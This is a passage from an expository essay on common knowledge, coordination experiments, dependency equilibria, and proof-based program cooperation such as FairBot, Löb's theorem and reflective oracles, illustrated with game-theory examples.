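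Lederman's main argument uses a game show. Two contestants can see each other's faces and a sapling, but not each other's buttons. If the sapling is taller than six inches and both press, they win $1,000,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the sapling is too short, pays $10,000. The sapling is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so of course both press. Yet each contestant can judge its height only to within six inches, and the other's impression of it to within one inch. One contestant knows that the sapling is at least 5 feet 4 inches tall, and knows that the other knows it is at least 5 feet 3. Each further level takes off another inch, and eventually the guaranteed height is below six inches. So it is not common knowledge that the sapling is tall enough, even though it is in plain view. Lederman concludes that common knowledge can't be what allows people to coordinate on things in plain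 view.

This is the investment game with more favorable payoffs. A contestant should press if she is more than about 1 percent confident that the other will, and for any p up to about ½, it is common p-belief that the sapling is tall enough. The example therefore counts heavily against explanations that require strict common knowledge, but not against those that require only common p-belief. Lederman's own explanation is simpler still, since it requires only that each contestant expect the other to press.

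Lederman argues that theorists assume common knowledge so freely because it is convenient. In the puzzle about messy faces at the barbecue, three diners need only a few levels of knowledge, and a hundred would need more, but still a finite number. Assuming common knowledge lets a theorist state the result once for any number of diners. Lederman compares this to treating objects as points in physics, which simplifies the equations but is not evidence that real objects have no length.

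Abram Demski, who proposed FixDT, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so he argues that the slightest doubt about whether it is common knowledge shows that it isn't. Nobody is ever completely certain that an announcement reached everyone, so on his view common knowledge never occurs. He assumes that knowledge requires certainty, but many philosophers disagree. Lederman's sapling argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

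Demski also thinks the generals' problem is easy. If messages get lost only 1 percent of the time, one general can announce that he will attack at noon and then do so, and the other should join him if the message arrives. A reader objected that the original problem requires a method certain to succeed, and that no such method exists. Demski accepted this, but his point is about what a sensible general should do, which the impossibility of a guarantee doesn't settle.

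He also describes a game in which common knowledge hurts the players. Two people each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets $10 more unless they tie. Each wants to name slightly less than the other, and common knowledge of this drives both to $0. People who are unsure how low the other will go may do much better.

The email game is harder for him, because the argument for going to the café already uses probabilities. Another reader suggested that people stop counting after a while and treat "five or more emails" as a single case. With the numbers above, this works. If each goes to the park after receiving at least five emails, someone who has received at least five can be at least 90 percent confident that the other has too. But if Ben checks and sees that he has received exactly five, his confidence drops to 47 percent. Demski objected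 that any rule for where to stop counting looks arbitrary. Ann and Ben also have to coordinate on stopping at about the same place.

### What people do

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, paired participants as a butcher and a baker, who could earn more by making hot dogs and buns together or each take a smaller, certain profit alone. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Some participants knew only that working together would pay well that day. Others also learned from a messenger that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew. A final group heard the news over a public loudspeaker.

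The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10 percent of people with private knowledge tried to work together, compared with just under half of those who had heard from the messenger about their partner's knowledge and about 90 percent of those who had heard the loudspeaker. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that the figures were about 15, 50 and 85 percent.

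Thomas and his co-authors conclude that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own. Their experiment shows that public news greatly changes what people do, but common p-belief would lead to the same change, because everyone expects everyone to hear a loudspeaker. Lederman would expect it too, because people have much practice with announcements. Nearly half of the participants also took the risk after a few levels of knowledge, which they would not have done if coordination strictly required common knowledge.

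Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested global games with a version of Morris and Shin's currency attack. Depending on the session, participants saw either the same figure for the currency's strength or slightly different ones. Whether or not the figure was public, most participants attacked only when it was on one side of a threshold. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often with public information, but behaviour did not become erratic, though the theory's multiple equilibria might suggest it would. Lederman cites the experiment as evidence that a lack of public information hinders coordination less than theory predicts.

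Duffy and Fisher (2005) tested whether a public signal can affect a market even if it carries no information. Their participants traded in a market with a high-price and a low-price equilibrium, and heard randomly chosen announcements that the forecast was high or low. When everyone submitted bids at once and traded at a single price, the announcements determined which equilibrium the market reached. They had less influence when participants could watch one another's offers as they traded. The wording also mattered, and announcements with no obvious connection to prices did not work. An uninformative forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling if people agree on how to interpret it and have no better information.

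### The canteen game

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the email game. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, at times between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must go either to the canteen or to the office. Meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to the office, and going to different places is much worse than either. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office.

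Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and can't come to the canteen. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and stays away for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival, back to the earliest bus, so the two can rule out a mismatch only by always going to the office.

The 802 participants were 680 online workers, who played up to 10 rounds for money, and 122 students, who played up to 30 rounds without pay. In each round they also said how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice. The workers began with $10 and lost some of it every round. A worker who was very certain lost about 1 cent if the pair met in the canteen and 2 cents if both went to the office, but $9.21 for a mistake.

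If both participants had always confidently gone to the office, they would have kept $9.80. On average they kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. About half of the participants who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, as did about 90 percent of those who arrived at 8:40. When one member of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places nearly half the time, and playing more rounds hardly changed this.

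Fewer than 4 percent of participants said afterwards that no arrival time would make the canteen safe, even if they could agree on one in advance. 89 percent said that someone who arrived at 8:10 would have common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, but acknowledge that participants may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

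Participants lost much of their money by being too confident, but their choices of where to go were mostly right, given where the others went. At the reported frequencies, someone who arrives at 8:40 has at least a 70 percent chance of finding her colleague in the canteen. Under the scoring rule, going there and reporting the lowest certainty would cost her at most about 90 cents on average, while going to the office would cost at least $1.39. The office is better only if her colleague has followed the whole argument, and almost nobody had. The participants were in something close to a bad equilibrium, and one person could not have escaped it by understanding the game.

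### What people think others know

None of these experiments directly shows what people are thinking. Corals release their eggs together at the full moon without thinking about what other corals know, and a loudspeaker might likewise prompt people to coordinate without reasoning about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, make this point about earlier work, including Pinker's own, so they tested only what people believe about other people's beliefs.

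In their first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, they are watering their garden together when a car crashes in front of them. In other versions, Sally learns about the crash privately from her roommate, who also tells her that Edward saw it. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to thoughts with six levels of knowing about knowing. When the crash was public, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for the crash itself and 76, 74 and 73 for two, four and six levels. Ratings for the deeper levels were much lower when the characters had learned of the event privately.

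A sentence with eighteen levels of knowledge is too hard to follow, so the researchers instead asked participants which of three commentators was right. One said Edward and Sally would know no matter how many levels were added, another said they would not, and the third said there was no way to tell. When the event was public, 63 percent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23 percent when only one character knew about the other. In a second study, 57 people saw cartoons of a coffee spill, and the figures were 90 percent when the spill was public and 18 percent when each character saw it privately.

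This fits Lewis's idea that a public event gives people reason to hold every level of belief without thinking any of them through. Participants also made the opposite mistake, giving ratings of 30 to 36 to deeper beliefs that characters with private knowledge had no grounds to hold. Two of the three researchers made the same mistake while designing the study, crediting a character with one level of belief too many until the third noticed.

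The samples are small, and De Freitas and colleagues count confident belief as knowledge, so their results fit common p-belief at least as well as strict common knowledge. Their participants also had nothing to gain or lose and no partner to meet. The study shows that people see a public event as grounds for deep mutual understanding, but it can't show that they rely on that understanding when they decide whether to go to the park.

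## Players whose choices depend on each other's predicted choices

In the stag hunt, Ann cooperates with Ben if she is confident enough that he will cooperate with her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she defects however confident she is, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game is named after a story about two criminals in separate cells, each of whom can betray the other for a lighter sentence.

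| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. Even if Ann is sure Ben will cooperate, she gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. This comparison holds Ben's choice fixed while hers varies, which may be a mistake if Ben thinks as she does or is a program that has read her source code.

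### Equilibria between linked choices

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) revives an idea he had put aside 24 years earlier because it seemed to make no causal sense. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the combinations of both players' acts in which every act with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on the player's choosing it. This applies EDT's standard to both players at once.

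Let c be the probability that Ben cooperates if Ann does, and d the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 2c to Ann, and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d. So cooperating is at least as good for her if c exceeds d by at least one half. The following distribution meets this condition exactly.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 0.375 | 0.125 |
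| **Ann defects** | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Here c is 0.75 and d is 0.25, so both acts are worth 1.5 to Ann. The same is true for Ben, so this is a dependency equilibrium, and both players do better in it than if they both defected.

It belongs to a series of equilibria in which each player cooperates with probability x, c is (1 + x)/2 and d is x/2. Each player then expects 1 + x. As x rises towards 1, the series approaches mutual cooperation with certainty, which is worth 2 to each player. At x = 1, Ann never defects, so the probability that Ben cooperates if she defects is undefined. Spohn solves this by counting a distribution as an equilibrium if it is the limit of distributions that give every combination of acts some probability, and if the acts chosen in the limit are at least as good there as the alternatives. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies. Ann cooperating while Ben defects does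 not, because she would get 0, and defecting is worth at least 1 to her whatever he does.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, and so is any pair of definite acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. But some dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose Ann and Ben are each equally likely to go to the café or the park, but are certain to miss each other. Whichever place Ann chooses, Ben is in the other, so both acts are worth 0 to her. Since neither act is better, the arrangement is a dependency equilibrium.

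*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set. It studies an intermediate concept that allows only the dependencies between players that a given graph specifies. Dependency equilibria make mutual cooperation consistent, but they don't explain why the players would hold the beliefs that support it.

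### What could link the choices?

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn explains how Ann's choice and Ben's can depend on each other without forming a causal loop. He separates each player's act from the state of mind that causes it. A state of mind lasts for some time, so Ann's can influence Ben's and his can influence hers before either acts. Their acts are then correlated, although neither causes the other.

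Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If someone decided long ago to take only one box, that decision may have influenced the prediction, and when she stands in front of the boxes she is only carrying out the decision. He had defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years before he adopted this view.

A causalist will object that a deliberating agent should treat her act as a free intervention, cut off from its earlier causes. On this view, her act is evidence only about its own effects, so Ann is engaging in magical thinking if she expects Ben to cooperate because she does. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus reply in *Dependency Equilibria* that game theory itself explains people's choices by their beliefs and desires, which have a history. The two criminals have long committed crimes together, and they need not give up the linked expectations they formed during that time just because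 the police have separated them.

This is a good reply for old partners. But Spohn also says that players should regard their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated, because this is how each of them can maximise conditional expected utility. That gives them a reason to want their decisions to be linked, but no evidence that they are. The shared history also ends once the players are in their cells, so if Ann reconsiders there and decides to defect, her change of mind has no effect on Ben. Spohn accepts that she may be tempted to defect, but regards doing so as a failure to carry out a rational decision. His account is therefore more convincing about what sort of person to become before the arrest than about what to do after it.

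### Linkings that come true if both believe them

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from what the players believe about the relation between their choices. He calls any restriction on their possible joint decisions a linking. A linking is self-confirming if the players make it true whenever both of them believe it. Three candidates for the Prisoner's Dilemma give different results:

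1. "We will choose alike." Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate and the linking is true.
2. "We will choose differently." Cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 3, so both defect and the linking is false.
3. "Each of us will choose as if our decisions were independent." Both defect, and the linking is true.

Armstrong suggests that CDT can be seen as accepting the third. In his own theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking. This resembles FixDT's choice among accurate forecasts, except that the forecast's accuracy depends on both players. If Ann believes the first linking and Ben the third, she cooperates, he defects and she gets nothing. Players whose positions differ may also prefer different linkings. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without an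 agreed way of dividing the gains, and sets the problem aside.

Some linkings are true only if nobody relies on them. In a simplified version of one of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin determines whether one agent works for a cause (heads) or two agents work for it in separate rooms (tails). A machine offers each agent a £0.68 coupon that pays the cause £1 if the coin landed tails. Each agent has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour, and if she does, the coupon is worth £0.05 more to her.

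If the agents believe they will decide alike, buying is worth ½ × 2 × 0.32 − ½ × 0.68, or −£0.02, to an agent who doesn't care about the colour, and £0.03 to one who likes it. Only those who like the colour buy, so two agents often decide differently. If each agent instead regards her decision as independent of the other's, buying is worth −£0.18 and −£0.13 respectively, so nobody buys and they all decide alike.

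### Programs that read each other

A program can read another program's source code, whereas Ann can't inspect Ben's reasoning. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player writes a program that reads the other player's program and then outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a simple program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate with each other. If a player submits anything else, the program defects, and that player gets a payoff of at most 1. But an extra blank space in one copy is enough to make both defect.

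A less fragile program might run the other program and copy its choice, but two such programs would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solves this by making the program cooperate immediately with some small probability, and run the other program only if it doesn't. If the probability is 0.05, the chain ends after about twenty simulations on average, and each program then copies the cooperation of the one it was running.

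In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, LaVictoire and colleagues use proofs instead of simulations. Their program, usually called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's program also cooperate with each other.

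FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is not obvious. To prove that the copy cooperates, it seems to need a proof that the copy finds a proof that the original cooperates, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

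### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let ⊢ P mean that a given proof system can prove P. Let □P be the statement, in the system's own language, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem then states:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that P would be true if P were provable, then it can prove P. The condition □P → P means that P is self-fulfilling, in the sense that a proof of P is enough to guarantee that P is true. Even a reliable system can prove this condition only for statements it can prove anyway.

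Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates, and B the statement that Ben's does. Both programs are FairBots, though their source code may differ.

1. ⊢ □B → A, because Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does.
2. ⊢ □A → B, for the same reason.
3. Let P be the statement "A and B". Anyone who has a proof of P can derive A and B separately, so ⊢ □P → (□A and □B).
4. From these three lines, ⊢ □P → P.
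5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P.
6. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a similar derivation for a FairBot and its copy. The derivation seems to avoid the endless series of proofs about proofs, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how. That proof uses a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

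1. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P), by the construction of Ψ.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), because if Ψ is provable, so is anything equivalent to it.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, because the system can check a proof and so prove that the proof exists.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption that ⊢ □P → P.
6. ⊢ Ψ, because line 5 is what Ψ means. It follows that ⊢ □Ψ.
7. ⊢ P, from lines 5 and 6.

A single sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless series, much as Harman's definition of common knowledge does.

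### Which prophecy comes true

Critch and colleagues also examine a program that reverses FairBot's rule. It defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and cooperates otherwise. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems kinder than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Let D be the statement that the program defects against its copy. The program's rule gives ⊢ □D → D, so ⊢ D by Löb's theorem, and both copies find the proof.

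| Rule | If the search finds nothing | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on a proof that the other cooperates | Defect | Both cooperate |
| Defect on a proof that the other defects | Cooperate | Both defect |

FairBot doesn't also prove that it will defect. A proof of its defection would lead it to defect only if there were no proof of its cooperation. To prove that there is none, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind can't do. The rule for acting on a proof therefore determines which self-fulfilling prediction comes true.

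This makes FairBot unlike Velleman's diner, who knows that she will have the salad if she believes she will, and the soup if she believes that. If a proof system could prove both conditionals with its own proofs in place of her beliefs, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that she has the salad and that she has the soup. If she can have only one, the system is inconsistent. A program can't have this kind of epistemic freedom, so its author has to settle the matter when writing the rule.

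If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot runs an additional proof search and defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described has unlimited time to look for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) removes this assumption, and Critch and colleagues build on the result with programs that examine only proofs of up to k characters. The limit matters even in easy cases. Suppose the program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect faces a program that always defects. It cooperates if the limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but finds a proof and defects if the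 limit is a billion.

The bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. So for large enough k, two bounded FairBots cooperate and two copies of the reverse program defect.

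These results don't require certainty about what the other program does. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies of this program with large k then both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 0.8 if q is 0.9. A different program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. Two copies of that program also cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

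Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when a bounded FairBot meets the reverse program, but they conjecture that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Searching all strings in alphabetical order for a proof also takes exponentially long. If the programmers put the right proof first in the search order, both programs finish immediately, but then the programmers have done most of the coordinating themselves.

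### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues asked whether one could prove Löb's theorem without the sentence Ψ, which is hard to relate to anything the agents do. A lemma by James Payor avoids Ψ by starting from a different condition:

If ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then ⊢ P.

The condition requires P to follow from a proof that P is self-fulfilling. The lemma has a short derivation:

1. ⊢ P → (□P → P), because anything implies a true statement.
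2. ⊢ □P → □(□P → P), because if P is provable, so is whatever follows from it.
3. ⊢ □P → P, from line 2 and the condition.
4. ⊢ □(□P → P), because the system has just proved line 3.
5. ⊢ P, from line 4 and the condition.

Suppose each member of a group runs a program that cooperates if it can prove that "if there is a proof that we will all cooperate, then we will all cooperate". If P is the statement that they all cooperate, the lemma's condition holds, so they all cooperate. Each of these programs looks for a proof that a prediction of cooperation would be self-fulfilling, whereas FairBot looks for a proof that the other player will cooperate. The lemma does not answer Critch and colleagues' question, because its condition is stronger than Löb's, but it gives a version of proof-based cooperation that is easier to explain and works for any number of players.

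Machine-learning systems have no short, readable code to prove things about. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, presented in 2026, Todorov, t Napel and Müller therefore let each player choose a list of numerical parameters, and everyone's behaviour depends on everyone's parameters. They derive a threshold at which players who selfishly adjust their own parameters move towards cooperation instead of defection. The threshold depends on how strongly a player's parameters affect the other player's behaviour compared with her own.

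The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above show why such a threshold exists. If Ann cooperates with probability p and Ben, independently, with probability q, her expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q. Raising p by 0.10 lowers her expected payoff by 0.10 if q stays the same, but she gains overall if the adjustment also raises q by more than 0.05. The threshold ratio is therefore one half. Todorov and colleagues say that the players also need a suitable starting point, as Skyrms's deliberators do.

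### Five or ten

A program that acts on proofs about its own choice can choose badly because of such a proof. Suppose a robot can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note. Its program searches for a proof that the robot would get more by taking the 5 than by taking the 10. If the program finds one, the robot takes the 5. Otherwise, the robot takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if the robot takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

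1. Suppose that P is provable. The robot then finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. The system can follow this reasoning, so ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. The robot finds the proof and takes the 5.

This is the five-and-ten problem. The robot knows that the notes are worth 5 and 10, and its proof system has proved nothing false, yet it takes the smaller note. The claim that taking the 10 would bring it nothing is true only because the robot never takes the 10. Demski's robot never learned that it could run its motor because it never tried. More experience would not help the robot choosing between the notes, because its error is using a logical "if" to judge an option that it rejects.

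One repair is to have the robot first look for a proof that it will not take a particular note, and take that note if it finds one. A sound system then can't prove that the robot won't take the 10. It can't prove P either, because P and the fact that the 10 is worth 10 together imply that the robot doesn't take it. The rule would be dangerous if one option were jumping off a cliff and the system were unsound. It also rules out cooperation with FairBot. If Ann's program followed the rule and the system could prove that the program cooperates, the system could also prove that it doesn't defect, and the program would then defect. FairBot therefore never finds a proof that Ann's program cooperates.

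Another repair is to have the robot search for the best result first. It looks for a proof that taking one of the notes would bring it 10, and takes that note if it finds the proof. If it doesn't, it looks for a proof that taking a note would bring it 5. The robot then acts only on a conditional about the note it actually takes, so the condition is met and the result follows. This solves the case of the two notes, but it requires a list of possible results in advance and a proof of what the best act would bring. When results are uncertain, or the proof is too long to find, the robot may settle for something worse.

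The robot could also choose at random one time in a hundred, so that it is never certain it will leave the 10. This costs it 2.5 cents on average, and much more if one option is disastrous. A random choice may also have different consequences from a deliberate one, as with Ann's accidental grab at box A.

Finally, a designer can specify what happens after each possible output, so the robot never has to infer it from a proof about its own code. The robot then compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10. But the designer must also decide which parts of the world change along with the output. If the robot's copy is also making a choice, CDT and functional decision theory disagree about whether the copy's output changes too.

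### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, take the last approach and give a CDT answer. They ask how players can predict each other perfectly without contradiction. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails, and Ann wins a dollar if their choices match, while Ben wins it if they don't. If both players are deterministic programs and each can work out what the other will do, no pair of choices is possible, because one player would always do better by switching.

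Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that programs can consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" That program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are allowed. This avoids the contradiction in the same way as telling the milder contrarian that there is a 50 percent chance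 he will stay at home. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions about programs that always finish.

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. If Ben hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth q to Ann and hare is worth ¾. Her program describes an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability (q − ¾ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. If q is above ¾, the oracle answers yes and she hunts stag; if q is below ¾, it answers no and she hunts hare. Ben's program does the same with Ann's probability of hunting stag, so the oracle's answers to the two programs must be consistent with each other.

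They can do so in three ways. The oracle's answers can lead both players to hunt stag, lead both to hunt hare, or be randomized so that each hunts stag with probability ¾. These are the game's Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some oracle produces it. They see this as a foundation for game theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of the agent's environment. But which equilibrium the players reach depends on the choice of oracle, not on their reasoning.

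In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect. Each compares its options by changing its own output while holding the other's fixed, so defecting always looks better by 1. FairBots cooperate because each makes its choice depend on a proof about the other's choice. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for cooperation, because the players must also respond to their predictions in a way that rewards cooperation.

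### Do people do anything comparable?

People can't read one another's source code, and judging by Critch and colleagues' audiences, even experts rarely discover Löb's argument on their own. Knowing the argument may not help. Critch and colleagues cite a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. By Löb's theorem, a patient who knew this and reasoned like a proof system would come to believe in the cure, and it would work. A real patient may know all this and still doubt, like someone trying to believe that the hidden card is green.

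People may still cooperate because they expect others to be like them. Spohn and colleagues call this a natural psychological tendency, though economists usually treat it as a fallacy. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum post, also bases cooperation on believed similarity instead of mutual prediction. With the payoffs above, Ann's cooperation would have to raise her estimate of the probability that Ben cooperates by 50 percentage points, which is a lot to infer about a stranger from one's own choice. If defecting gained her only 0.1 whatever he did, 5 points would be enough. Similarity is therefore a more plausible reason for small sacrifices than for large ones, and only for people who reason as EDT recommends.

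The case for cooperating under partial transparency doesn't depend on EDT, because a player's intention causally influences the other's choice. Suppose Ben wants to cooperate with Ann only if she will cooperate with him, and he can often tell from her face what she intends. If he notices an intention to defect with probability t, and otherwise trusts her, defecting is worth 3(1 − t) + t, or 3 − 2t, to her. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better when t is above one half. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have studied such "translucent" players, and Critch and colleagues consider translucency more realistic for human institutions than complete openness.

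Critch and colleagues also think that institutions could imitate FairBot. They imagine two institutions whose policies and culture will lead each to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives inspect both institutions and attach their findings to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and cooperate. The statement is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

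Transparency might also set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of conflict. Some institutions cooperate only because they know little about each other, and would defect if they could confidently predict that the other would defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions change such policies before they reveal their inner workings.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison with Löb's theorem is loose. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists and that a program that searches long enough will find it, whereas an official who reads the statement may doubt it. If each institution prefers to cooperate whenever the other will, they are in a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a public statement can help for the reasons that Schelling and Lewis gave. Critch and colleagues say that most of the work lies in adopting the policies and making them visible.
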